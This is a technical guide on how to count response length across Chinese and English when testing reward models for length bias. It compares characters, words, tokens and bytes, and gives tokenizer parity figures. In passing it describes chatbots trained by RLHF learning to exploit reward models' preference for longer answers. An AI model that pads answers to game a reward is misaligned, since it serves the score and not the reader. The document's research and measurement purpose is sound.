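# How to count response length in Chinese and English when testing reward models for length bias

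## What a reward-length test measures and why two languages complicate it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which estimates how good people would find the response. Chatbot developers use it in place of human judges, who are too slow and too expensive to score every answer a chatbot writes during training. Since at least 2023, researchers have found that reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, even when the extra length adds nothing. Testing for this bias requires measuring length, which is harder when a model works in both Chinese and English because the same content takes very different numbers of characters, words, tokens and bytes in the two languages.

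### How a reward model gets its scores

Training starts from pairs. A rater sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The network then learns from many thousands of such choices by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, give the standard form, here for a single pair:

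loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response the rater preferred, y_l the other response, and r the reward. The logistic function σ converts the reward for y_w minus the reward for y_l into a probability that y_w is preferred. The loss is higher when that probability is lower. Equal rewards give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if y_w scores 2 points higher than y_l, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

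The formula uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero. If both responses in every training pair are in the same language, the loss does not determine how high Chinese answers should score relative to English ones.

Developers use the reward model to train the chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zhao and colleagues describe three stages, in which developers fine-tune the chatbot on example answers, train the reward model, and then run reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) write the objective as the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's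 starting behavior. Within that limit, training reinforces whatever raises the score, and writing more is an easy change to make. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) point out in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* that developers also use reward models to label preference data, and that a chatbot trained on those labels can pick up the same bias and become needlessly wordy.

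### Length bias and its symptom

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher when their quality is no better. A tester can directly compute the reward-length correlation, which is the correlation between reward and response length over a set of responses. A positive correlation is a symptom of length bias but doesn't prove it, because the longer responses may also be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward rises with length when the additional tokens carry real information.

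In an early study, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted reward against length for 4,000 chatbot outputs and found a strong correlation. They suspected that human annotators lean towards longer answers and that the reward model learns this shortcut from them. A plot like this can't show on its own whether longer answers score higher because they are longer or because they are better.

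Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt in three English datasets, which covered web question answering, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogue. They correlated reward with length among the eight responses to each prompt, so that differences between prompts would not affect the result. The average correlations were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. They then trained a chatbot on a reward that depended only on how close the answer came to a target number of tokens. Compared with the chatbot before reinforcement learning, the length-only version won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while chatbots trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Singhal and colleagues concede that the judges, which were also language models, may favor length too, so some of the measured gain may come from the judging. Still, the learned reward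 did better than the length-only reward on only one of the three datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found statistically significant length-related bias in all five reward models they tested. An older model rewarded wordiness, while several newer ones penalized it, so testers should be ready for bias in either direction. The study's design accounts for the fact that a longer answer may deserve a higher score. For each of a set of school mathematics questions, they took a correct answer (171 words on average), a padded version of a correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). They then checked how often each correct version outscored the incorrect one. Because both versions are correct, an unbiased model should do equally well with either.

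The relation between reward and length may be nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, levels off among longer ones, and in some cases falls slightly among the longest.

These papers count length in different units. Singhal and colleagues used tokens, Fein and colleagues gave their averages in words, Shinoda and colleagues used characters, and Zhao and colleagues reported both characters and tokens. In English alone this probably matters little. If English text runs at around four characters per token, the character count is roughly four times the token count, and multiplying every length by the same constant leaves a correlation unchanged. If the dataset also includes Chinese answers, the multiplier is no longer the same for every answer.

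### How a tokenizer makes Chinese cheap or expensive

A model's tokenizer splits text into units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, one or more Chinese characters, or part of a character. Most current language models use a method called byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from data compression.

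Training starts by splitting the text into its smallest symbols. The algorithm then counts every pair of neighboring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. In a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues, the training text consists of the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to an end-of-word marker, because two of the words end in "r". The next two merges build "lo" and then "low", and the fourth builds a word-final "er". The tokenizer can then split "lower", which was not in the training text, into two tokens, "low" and "er". To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them.

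Modern versions start from bytes instead of letters, which puts Chinese at a disadvantage. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three, as Kim and Jung (2026) explain in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*. A Chinese character therefore starts as three symbols, and the tokenizer needs two merges to make it a single token and more to do the same for a two-character word.

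Whether those merges happen depends on the training text. The vocabulary has a fixed size, each merge adds one entry, and the most frequent pairs are merged first, so a tokenizer trained on almost no Chinese is unlikely to merge many Chinese bytes. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the order of the merges to infer the makeup of the training text. They estimate that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on text that was 99% English, and that Meta's original LLaMA tokenizer was trained only on languages in Latin or Cyrillic script. They estimate that 39% of the training text for the later GPT-4o tokenizer was not English.

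Kim and Jung trained tokenizers on two mixtures of equal size. One imitated the estimated GPT-4o mixture, with 43% English and 1.2% Chinese, and the other had 45% of each. The English shares were similar, so the main difference was that Chinese replaced other languages in the second mixture. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the tokenizer trained on the first mixture had 2,643 entries containing Chinese characters, and the one trained on the second had 40,513.

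They also measured the effect on parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, aligned sentence by sentence. At the largest vocabulary they trained for each mixture, tokenizer parity (the Chinese token count divided by the English one) was 1.36 for the first tokenizer and 0.97 for the second. The second tokenizer had the smaller vocabulary (about 152,000 against 200,000), so vocabulary size doesn't explain the drop.

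Developers can adjust more than the mix. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Chinese part of the vocabulary separately and cutting the maximum length of a Chinese entry from 16 characters to 5. The reason given is that the standard software treats a Chinese character and a Latin letter as units of the same size, which the report describes as a poor fit for Chinese.

### One answer, several lengths

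To use round illustrative figures, an English answer might have 1,500 characters and a Chinese answer with the same content about 500. Whether the English answer counts as longer depends on whether length means characters or content.

The English response is three times as long as the Chinese one in characters. *Reading into neuronal oscillations in the visual system* gives averages of 4.5 letters per English word and 1.5 characters per Chinese word. Allowing one character for the space after each English word, the English response has about 270 words and the Chinese one about 330. *Token & Token Usage*, a help page from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, estimates roughly 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. The byte counts follow from the UTF-8 rule.

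| Unit | English answer | Chinese answer | Which is longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 1,500 | 500 | English, by a factor of 3 |
| Words | about 270 | about 330 | Chinese, by about a fifth |
| Tokens (DeepSeek's rule) | 450 | 300 | English, by half |
| UTF-8 bytes | 1,500 | 1,500 | neither |

The token row is the least reliable. DeepSeek's rule implies a Chinese-to-English ratio of 0.67 for this pair, well below the 0.97 and 1.36 that Kim and Jung measured on real translations. At a ratio of 1.36, the Chinese answer would be longer than the English one. DeepSeek warns that the conversion varies between models, so a tester should run the actual tokenizer on the text.

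Now suppose that a reward model gives the Chinese answer the higher score. It has preferred the shorter answer if we count characters, but the longer one if we count words. If we count bytes, length doesn't explain the preference. A dataset that mixes the two languages contains many comparisons like this, so the choice of unit can raise or lower the overall correlation between length and reward without any change in how the reward model behaves.

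### Three reasons to count

Which unit is right depends on why one is counting, and there are at least three different reasons.

One purpose of a reward-length test is to diagnose bias by finding out what the reward responds to. If the bias comes from human raters, as Shen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both suggest, the natural unit is whatever makes an answer look long to a rater in each language, rather than tokens, which raters don't see. But the reward model receives only tokens, so if the network is reacting to the length of its own input, the count from its own tokenizer is closer to the cause. The studies of length bias above can't distinguish between these explanations because they used English data, in which all the units rise and fall roughly together. A comparison across languages also requires that equal content count as roughly equal length. Otherwise, a difference in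 language will look like a difference in length.

Another reason is to spare readers from padding. For that purpose, length should mean something like reading time, which character counts predict poorly. *Reading into neuronal oscillations in the visual system* notes that Chinese words have a third as many characters as English words have letters, but Chinese readers are not three times as fast. Liversedge, Olkoniemi and colleagues revisited a 2016 eye-tracking study of Chinese, Finnish and English in which overall sentence reading times did not differ between the languages; in the newer data, Chinese readers were somewhat faster. If equal content takes roughly equal time to read, then a limit of 1,000 characters is strict for English and generous for Chinese. A length penalty (an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to length) counted in characters would subtract three times as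 much for the English answer in the example as for the Chinese one. Counting words or bytes would treat the two languages more equally, though for bytes this is a coincidence of how computers store text. These experiments timed single sentences, and reading a long chatbot answer may be different.

The third reason is computing cost, and here tokens are plainly the right unit. According to *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026), the computation in standard attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the number of tokens. DeepSeek and the Chinese company StepFun also bill by the token, and StepFun's *Pricing Overview* gives a figure of about 1.6 characters per token for typical Chinese text. The count has to come from the tokenizer of the chatbot that writes the answers, which may differ from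 the reward model's. If that tokenizer handles Chinese badly, a Chinese answer can cost a third more to produce than its English equivalent while taking no longer to read. A penalty in tokens would then push the chatbot to say less in Chinese, which makes sense as a way to save money but is hard to justify as a correction for bias.

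## What characters, words, tokens and bytes each count

One short sentence shows how much the counts differ by unit and language. "The cat sat on the mat" has 6 words and 22 characters (17 letters and 5 spaces), and takes 22 bytes in UTF-8. A Chinese translation, 猫坐在垫子上, has 6 characters and no spaces, and takes 18 bytes at 3 bytes per character. It has 5 words: 猫 (cat), 坐 (sit), 在 (at), 垫子 (mat) and 上 (on top), or 4 if 坐在 ("sit on") is counted as one word.

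Tokens are hard to count by hand, because the result depends on thousands of merges. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026), a teaching page, gives counts from three tokenizers for a different pair: "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please." and 我想买一张去东京的火车票。

| Unit | Cat, English | Cat, Chinese | Ticket, English | Ticket, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | 22 | 6 | 52 | 13 |
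| Words | 6 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Tokens (GPT-4) | no count | no count | 13 | 15 |
| Tokens (GPT-5) | no count | no count | 13 | 12 |
| Tokens (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | no count | no count | 13 | 14 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 22 | 18 | 52 | 39 |

Everything in the table except the tokens was counted by hand. The university's page gives 51 characters for the English ticket sentence, which is one too few. In English, all three tokenizers use one token per word and one per punctuation mark. The Chinese sentence has more tokens than the English one with two of the tokenizers and fewer with the third. The two sentences don't match exactly, because a native speaker advised leaving out the Chinese word for "please".

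### Characters

A character count is normally a count of Unicode code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to letters, Chinese characters, punctuation marks and emoji. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) uses this definition and leaves out line endings. The count needs no dictionary or model, so two people who follow the same rules will get the same answer, but papers often don't state their rules.

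The same text can have different character counts in different software. Python's `len()` counts code points, but JavaScript's `length` property counts 16-bit units, so JavaScript counts most emoji and some rare Chinese characters as two. Unicode also allows é to be written as one code point or as two, the letter e followed by an accent. ETSI's *Global Information Management Metrics eXchange Volume (GMX-V)* (2012), a standard for measuring the size of translation jobs, requires text to be in a single agreed form (Normalization Form C) before it is counted.

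Spaces matter more, because English has them and Chinese mostly doesn't. ETSI counts characters, white space and punctuation separately. "The black cat eats." has 15 characters, 3 white-space characters and 1 punctuation mark by its method, while its ordinary string length is 19. Leaving out spaces shortens "The cat sat on the mat" from 22 characters to 17 but doesn't change the length of the Chinese version, so the English is 2.8 times as long as the Chinese instead of 3.7 times.

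Full-width forms cause a further problem. These are a second set of Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks in Unicode, each as wide as a Chinese character. Chinese writers routinely use the full-width comma (，), and full-width letters such as Ａ appear in some texts. Each full-width form is one character, like its ordinary half-width counterpart, but takes three bytes instead of one. A program that looks for the letters A to Z will also miss the full-width ones. *Segmenting Natural Language Sentences via Lexical Unit Analysis* (2020) describes converting all digits, punctuation and Latin letters to half-width because the training and test data used different forms.

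ETSI's list of punctuation marks includes the block of code points that contains the Chinese full stop (。) but omits the one that contains the full-width comma, question mark and exclamation mark. A program that followed the list literally would treat the full stop in a Chinese sentence as punctuation and the comma as an ordinary character. Normalization Form C doesn't fix this because it leaves full-width forms unchanged.

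Conventions for counting Chinese characters also differ on punctuation. Microsoft Word's count of Asian characters includes it, according to *Asian character count*, a post on a translation software forum, but the benchmark LIFEBench leaves it out. Either convention works for a length test if the tester applies it to both languages and says so.

### Words

Splitting English text at spaces gives a usable word count, but the rules for what counts as a word are not fully settled. ETSI follows Unicode's rules for word boundaries but keeps hyphenated words whole, so "out-of-the-box" is one word. It gives the example "This sentence/text unit has a word count of 11 words." Splitting at spaces finds only ten, because it counts "sentence/text" as one word. The Unicode Consortium notes that methods for counting words vary across systems and languages, and asks whether numbers should count.

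Splitting text at spaces doesn't work for counting Chinese words. It gives a count of one for 猫坐在垫子上, and also for a 300-character paragraph with no spaces. Counting the words requires a segmenter, a program that uses a dictionary, statistics or a trained network to decide where each word ends.

Where to divide Chinese text into words is often ambiguous. In *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese*, Sproat, Shih and colleagues give the example 日文章魚怎麼說, "How do you say octopus in Japanese?" The correct division is 日文 (Japanese), 章魚 (octopus), 怎麼 (how) and 說 (say). But 日 can stand for Japan, 文章 means "essay" and 魚 means "fish", so a dictionary alone also permits the division 日, 文章, 魚, 怎麼 and 說.

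People also disagree about where Chinese words begin and end. Sproat and colleagues asked six native speakers to divide 100 sentences, containing 4,372 characters, by marking every place where they might plausibly pause when reading aloud. For each pair of speakers, they treated one person's division as correct and calculated the precision and recall of the other's. The average of precision and recall across all pairs was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two people can place boundaries differently and still end up with the same number of words, so this figure doesn't measure how much their word counts differ. The instruction about pauses may also have produced longer units than a linguist would choose.

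*Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how segmentation affects the word count. It starts from the GSD treebank, a collection of Chinese sentences in which annotators had already marked the words, and adds three versions that follow other segmentation schemes.

| Scheme | Words in the same text |
| --- | --- |
| GSD (the original annotation) | 12,012 |
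| PKU (Peking University corpus) | 10,890 |
| CTB (Penn Chinese Treebank) | 10,856 |
| LTP (a Chinese language-processing toolkit) | 10,703 |

The original GSD scheme gives 12% more words than LTP. The other three are within 2% of one another. Much of the gap comes from compounds and names. GSD divides 中山南路 (Zhongshan South Road) into three words and 医学人文博物馆 (Medical Humanities Museum) into four, while LTP counts each as one word. The figures may understate how far the schemes differ, because Chen and colleagues' procedure could join neighboring GSD words but never split one, so no version could have more words than the original.

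Chinese corpora also differ in how they divide personal names into words. The Penn Chinese Treebank treats a full name as a single word, while the Peking University corpus tends to segment more finely, according to *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models* (2018). *Combine CRF and MMSEG to Boost Chinese Word Segmentation in Social Media* (2015) reports the same difference over names between the Peking University corpus and another widely used corpus, MSR, as well as differences over some numerals. The word count of an answer about historical figures would therefore vary more between schemes than that of an answer about cooking.

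Segmenters also make errors in applying their own scheme. *Segmenting Natural Language Sentences via Lexical Unit Analysis* lists a 2018 segmenter with F1 scores between 96 and 98 on five standard test sets. F1 is a measure out of 100 that combines the two kinds of match in Sproat and colleagues' comparison. *State-of-the-art Chinese Word Segmentation with Bi-LSTMs* (2018) describes a manual check of 104 errors, 34 of which came from inconsistent annotation in the test data. When Chen and colleagues trained one program to reproduce each of their four schemes, its F1 ranged from 87 to 94, so retraining a segmenter on the same standard doesn't guarantee the same words.

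If one segmenter finds 10% more words than another in every Chinese answer, switching between them won't change a correlation within the Chinese answers, but it will change a comparison of Chinese and English lengths. A tester who counts Chinese words should name the segmenter, its version and the scheme it follows, and ideally repeat the analysis with a second segmenter.

The translation industry, which bills by length, mostly avoids word segmentation. An early draft of the GMX-V standard, hosted by the standards body OASIS, describes word counts as having "little relevance" for Chinese. The first published version let users leave them out. After feedback from users, ETSI's 2012 version added a conversion that divides the character count by 2.8 to get the word count. The translation platform Transifex once counted Chinese words by splitting at white space. Its *Word Count Change for Japanese,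 Chinese, and Korean* announced a switch to counting words as half the number of symbols.

ETSI's rule converts a 500-character Chinese answer to 179 words, and Transifex's converts it to 250. The average of 1.5 characters per word used earlier for the illustrative answer would give about 330. Both industry rules are billing conventions that divide the character count by a constant, so a correlation within Chinese is exactly the same with either rule as with characters.

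### Tokens

A token count is exact, but readers can repeat or interpret it only if the tester names the tokenizer, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Zheng and Zhou trained a tokenizer on Chinese Wikipedia, and it produced 313 tokens per line on held-out Wikipedia text. The tokenizer of Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba, produced 415 on the same kind of text, or 33% more. The comparison favors Zheng and Zhou's tokenizer, which was trained on Wikipedia and only had to cover Chinese.

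Naming only the company also leaves a token count ambiguous, because one company's models can use different tokenizers. GPT-4's tokenizer has about 100,000 entries and GPT-5's has about 200,000. The Chinese ticket request is 15 tokens with the older tokenizer and 12 with the newer one, while the English request is 13 with both. A developer who switched from the older tokenizer to the newer one would get lower token counts for the same Chinese answers.

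Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's models, gives a rule of thumb like DeepSeek's: 3 to 4 characters per token for English and 1.5 to 1.8 for Chinese. By this rule, the cat sentences would be 5.5 to 7.3 tokens in English and 3.3 to 4 in Chinese, ranges wide enough to alter a comparison.

Chatbot software adds tokens that are not part of the answer. Qwen describes a template that puts a marker and a role name before each turn and another marker after it, and adds a default instruction to the model if the developer doesn't supply one. The University of New Mexico had to subtract 7 tokens from each count that Anthropic's interface returned. Adding 7 to every count doesn't change a correlation, but it would have made a 13-token sentence look like 20 tokens. The effect is small for answers of several hundred tokens. The simplest rule is to count only the text of the response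 and report any overhead separately.

Tokens also don't always match words or characters. In Qwen's tokenizer, the space before an English word is part of the word's token, and some tokens contain only one or two of the three bytes that make up a Chinese character. This makes it hard to count how many tokens of an answer are Chinese and how many are English. Splitting the text into pieces and tokenizing each one can give a different total from tokenizing the whole, because the tokenizer may have merged text across a split.

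### Bytes

A byte count depends only on the text and its encoding. In UTF-8, English letters, digits and ASCII punctuation take one byte each, while accented Latin letters and Cyrillic letters take two. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, but rare ones outside Unicode's main block take four, as do most emoji.

A description of byte counts has to include the encoding, because the two cat sentences come close in length only under UTF-8. In UTF-16, another common encoding, every character in both sentences takes two bytes, so the English has 44 bytes and the Chinese has 12. In GBK, an older Chinese encoding, the English has 22 bytes and the Chinese has 12.

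Byte counts also depend on typography. A curly quotation mark takes three bytes and a straight one takes one, so a chatbot that uses curly marks will produce slightly longer answers in bytes than one that uses straight marks, even if the words are the same. The difference is small in prose but could matter for short answers full of quotations or symbols.

### How two recent benchmarks count

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested whether 26 language models can write to a requested length. They took 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked for ten different lengths from 16 to 8,192, phrased as "equal to", "at most" or "at least". For English they measured length in words and for Chinese in characters. Their basic measure is the length deviation:

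length deviation = (actual length − requested length) / requested length

When asked for an exact length, most models wrote longer outputs in Chinese than in English, relative to the target. For example, when the target was 128 units, GPT-4o mini's output was 4% too short in English and 39% too long in Chinese. But o3-mini was almost exact in English at most lengths and somewhat short in Chinese.

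These percentages are useful within each language, since a user who asks GPT-4o mini for 128 Chinese characters can expect to get too many. But they don't show that the model is wordier in Chinese. They correspond to outputs of about 123 English words and 178 Chinese characters. The illustrative answer used earlier took about 270 English words or 500 Chinese characters to express the same content, and at that rate 178 characters hold about as much as 96 English words. The Chinese output probably contained less than the English one even though it overran its target, because 128 characters was a smaller request.

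The comparison also can't isolate the effect of language, since the Chinese and English tasks came from different datasets. The longer Chinese outputs might come from misreading the target as a number of Chinese words rather than from verbosity. At 1.5 characters per word, a model that made this mistake would write about 50% too many characters. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether Chinese is harder. The main text reports that nearly all models score worse in Chinese, while an appendix finds neither language consistently better or worse. Both parts report longer Chinese outputs. The benchmark tests how well models follow length instructions, so it provides no direct evidence about reward models.

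In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models as judges by having each model read two responses and choose the better one. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses with human preferences, in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. On average, the judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and humans chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. For overall quality, judges and humans chose the longer response almost equally often when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than humans did. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that content varies along with length, so the gap doesn't isolate a preference for verbosity.

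They measured length in "whitespace-separated tokens", which are the pieces left after splitting text at spaces, not a language model's tokens, so this is really a word count. It is a reasonable choice because all seven languages put spaces between words and every comparison is between two responses in the same language.

Counting words by white space would not work for Chinese. A Chinese response of two plain paragraphs would have a length of 2, while a list of ten short items could have a length of 10 or 20, depending on the markers, even if the paragraphs contained far more text. The count would also depend on whether the writer puts spaces around English words. "I write code in Python" might be 我用Python写代码, which counts as one piece, or 我用 Python 写代码, which counts as three. A correlation between reward and this measure would reflect paragraph breaks, lists and English terms. If a reward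 model gave lists higher rewards, the result would look like length bias. Counting Chinese characters instead would be enough to extend the method to Chinese, since each comparison would stay within one language.

### Answers that mix Chinese, English, code and markup

Many answers from Chinese chatbots contain English product names, program code, formulas and Markdown, which uses asterisks and similar marks for bold type, headings and lists. Character, word and byte counts all work differently for these parts than for Chinese prose.

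Code is the largest problem for character counts. It is mostly Latin letters and symbols, so it is about as long in a Chinese answer as in an English one. Suppose an explanation takes 900 characters in English and 300 in Chinese, and both answers contain the same 600 characters of code. The prose is a third as long in Chinese, but the whole answer is 60% as long (900 characters against 1,500). Programming answers will therefore look unusually long among Chinese answers. If the reward model also scores programming answers differently, subject matter will affect the correlation between reward and length.

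Markup has the opposite imbalance, adding proportionally more to the Chinese character count. Bold type in Markdown needs two asterisks on each side, which triple the length of the two-character word 重点 but add less than half to the length of its English equivalent, "key point". Formulas can also take more characters to write than the reader sees. In LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematics, the fraction a over b takes 11 characters but appears on the screen as two letters and a line.

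The same number can have different lengths within a single language. In Chinese, a million can be written as 一百万 (3 characters, 9 bytes), 100万 (4 characters, 6 bytes) or 1,000,000 (9 characters, 9 bytes).

LIFEBench counts mixed text by adding the number of Chinese characters to the number of English words. At least some Chinese speakers count the same way. In *The way Writer counting Chinese words is not correct*, a bug report for the word processor LibreOffice, Huang (2012) complains that the program counted "蘋果 apple" as two words when a Chinese user would expect three, two for the characters and one for the English word. The rule is convenient for telling users how much they have written, but a Chinese character and an English word are not equivalent amounts of text. For example, replacing 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) with "AI" reduces the count from 4 to 1.

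The code that counts words can also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues find English words with a search pattern that matches a run of Latin letters, digits and apostrophes with a word boundary on each side. The pattern splits "out-of-the-box" into four words. It also finds no English word in 我用Python写代码, because Python's default mode treats Chinese characters as parts of words and so sees no boundary between 用 and P. With spaces around "Python", the pattern finds the word. A tester should try such a counter on a few sentences that mix Chinese and English before using it on a dataset.

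A safer procedure keeps the parts separate:

1. Take only the text of the response, without the prompt or chat template. Make a copy for counting, so that the reward model still scores the original.
2. In the copy, apply Normalization Form C and convert full-width letters and digits to half-width.
3. Set aside code blocks, short pieces of code within sentences, formulas and web addresses, and count their characters separately. Then remove the Markdown marks and count those too.
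4. Divide the remaining prose by script. Count Chinese characters, English words, numerals, punctuation and spaces, each under its own heading. Use Unicode's full set of Chinese characters, since the range in LIFEBench's rule omits rarer ones.
5. Count bytes and tokens on the original response as a whole, naming the encoding and the tokenizer.
6. Report what share of the responses, and of their total length, each part makes up in each language.

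Step 6 needs a named unit too, as this example shows. The sentence `` 用 Python 的 `len(s)` 可以得到字符串长度。 `` means that Python's `len(s)` gives the length of a string.

| Part | Characters | UTF-8 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese characters | 11 | 33 |
| English word | 6 | 6 |
| Code | 6 | 6 |
| Markdown marks | 2 | 2 |
| Spaces | 4 | 4 |
| Full stop | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 54 |

Chinese characters make up 37% of this sentence by characters and 61% by bytes, though any reader would call it Chinese. A rule such as "treat a response as Chinese if more than half of it is Chinese" would therefore classify it as Chinese when counting bytes but not when counting characters. Splitting at spaces gives a length of 5, and LIFEBench's rule gives 14 because its pattern also finds two "words" in the code.

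The support for this procedure comes mostly from practice in the translation industry. ETSI's standard excludes formatting codes from word and character counts and reports them separately. In its version of the black-cat sentence, one word is bold and another is italic, which adds four formatting codes but leaves the word and character counts unchanged. ETSI designed the standard to let clients and translators agree on a price, and didn't test whether separate counts predict anything. LIFEBench is a precedent for dividing text by script, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare that method with others. It is untested whether separating code and markup changes the measured length bias of a Chinese-English reward model. The arithmetic above suggests that it would in datasets with a lot of code, but would make little difference in ordinary conversation.

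A tester can easily check this by running the analysis twice, once on all responses and once on those with almost no code, formulas or foreign-language text. If the results agree, the choice of rule for mixed text doesn't matter much for that dataset. Otherwise, the code-heavy responses need a separate analysis.

| Unit | What it requires | Main failure | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characters | A rule for spaces, punctuation and full-width forms | The same content takes far more characters in English than in Chinese | Comparing responses within one language, especially Chinese |
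| Words | Word-boundary rules for English; a named segmenter and scheme for Chinese | Splitting at spaces can turn a Chinese paragraph into one word | English prose; Chinese only with a fixed segmenter |
| Tokens | The exact tokenizer, and a rule for template tokens | The ranking of two texts can change with the tokenizer | Computing cost, and the length of the reward model's own input |
| Bytes | The encoding, normally UTF-8 | Depends on how computers store each script, and varies with typography | A quick, repeatable check alongside another unit |

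## How to measure the length ratio between Chinese and English

To compare the lengths of Chinese and English answers, a tester needs a length ratio, which is the number of units in a Chinese text divided by the number in its English equivalent. The ratio is about one third for characters and slightly under 1 for bytes. For tokens, published values range from 0.93 to 4.99 depending on the tokenizer, so the tester has to measure the ratio for the tokenizer in use.

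### Four measures, only one of which compares content

Research on tokenizers mostly relies on four measures:

tokens per word = tokens ÷ words

characters per token = characters ÷ tokens

bytes per token = UTF-8 bytes ÷ tokens

tokenizer parity = tokens in the Chinese texts ÷ tokens in the same texts in English

Papers also call tokens per word "fertility" and parity the "token premium". Parity requires parallel text and uses the same tokenizer on both sides. The other three measures each describe text in a single language, so they need no translations, but comparing their values for Chinese and English can be misleading.

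*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang et al., 2025) explains why total token counts on parallel text are a better measure than tokens per word, bytes per token or characters per token. Parallel text has the same content in each language, so any difference in total tokens comes from the language and the tokenizer. Tokens per word doesn't hold content constant, because there is no accepted definition of a word and languages put different amounts of meaning into one. The paper's example is a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Bytes per token has a similar flaw because languages need different numbers of bytes for the same content, and so does characters per token because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

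Comparing tokens per word can greatly overstate how much two languages differ in token length. Sharma (2026), in *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, compared Sanskrit with Hindi on 1,012 parallel sentences, using four widely used tokenizers. Sanskrit fuses neighboring words, so its sentences contained 16,975 words, compared with 25,643 in Hindi. Sanskrit used 60% to 74% more tokens per word than Hindi, but the token totals for the same sentences differed by only 6% to 35%.

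In Chinese, the choice of segmenter adds to the error. Two recent papers report tokens per Chinese word for Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) got 1.21 with a Chinese segmenter, while *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) got 12.1 by splitting the text at white space. Chiu lists this as a limitation of the toolkit.

### Parity for fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues measured parity for fourteen existing tokenizers using FLORES-200, a collection of English sentences that professionals translated into about 200 languages.

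| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Chinese word | Chinese-English parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 250,680 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.93 |
| ByT5 (Google) | 259 | 4.40 | 5.00 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 151,646 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Aya (Cohere) | 255,029 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-2 (Google) | 256,128 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| XGLM (Meta) | 256,008 | 1.23 | 2.19 | 1.15 |
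| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 200,000 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2 (Meta) | 128,256 | 1.26 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| mBERT (Google) | 110,000 | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 130,000 | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.43 |
| Comma (Common Pile) | 64,000 | 1.44 | 2.45 | 1.94 |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 32,064 | 1.24 | 3.44 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 50,257 | 1.30 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| TokenMonster (independent) | 32,000 | 1.75 | 4.92 | 4.99 |

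GPT-2 and TokenMonster, the only tokenizers in the set built for English alone, have the two highest values. TokenMonster uses almost as many tokens per Chinese word as ByT5, which makes every byte a token, so it must have very few entries for Chinese. TokenMonster's English tokens can also span multiple words, which lowers the English count and raises the ratio further.

A low parity doesn't mean that a tokenizer is economical. ByT5 treats the two languages almost equally because it is expensive for both.

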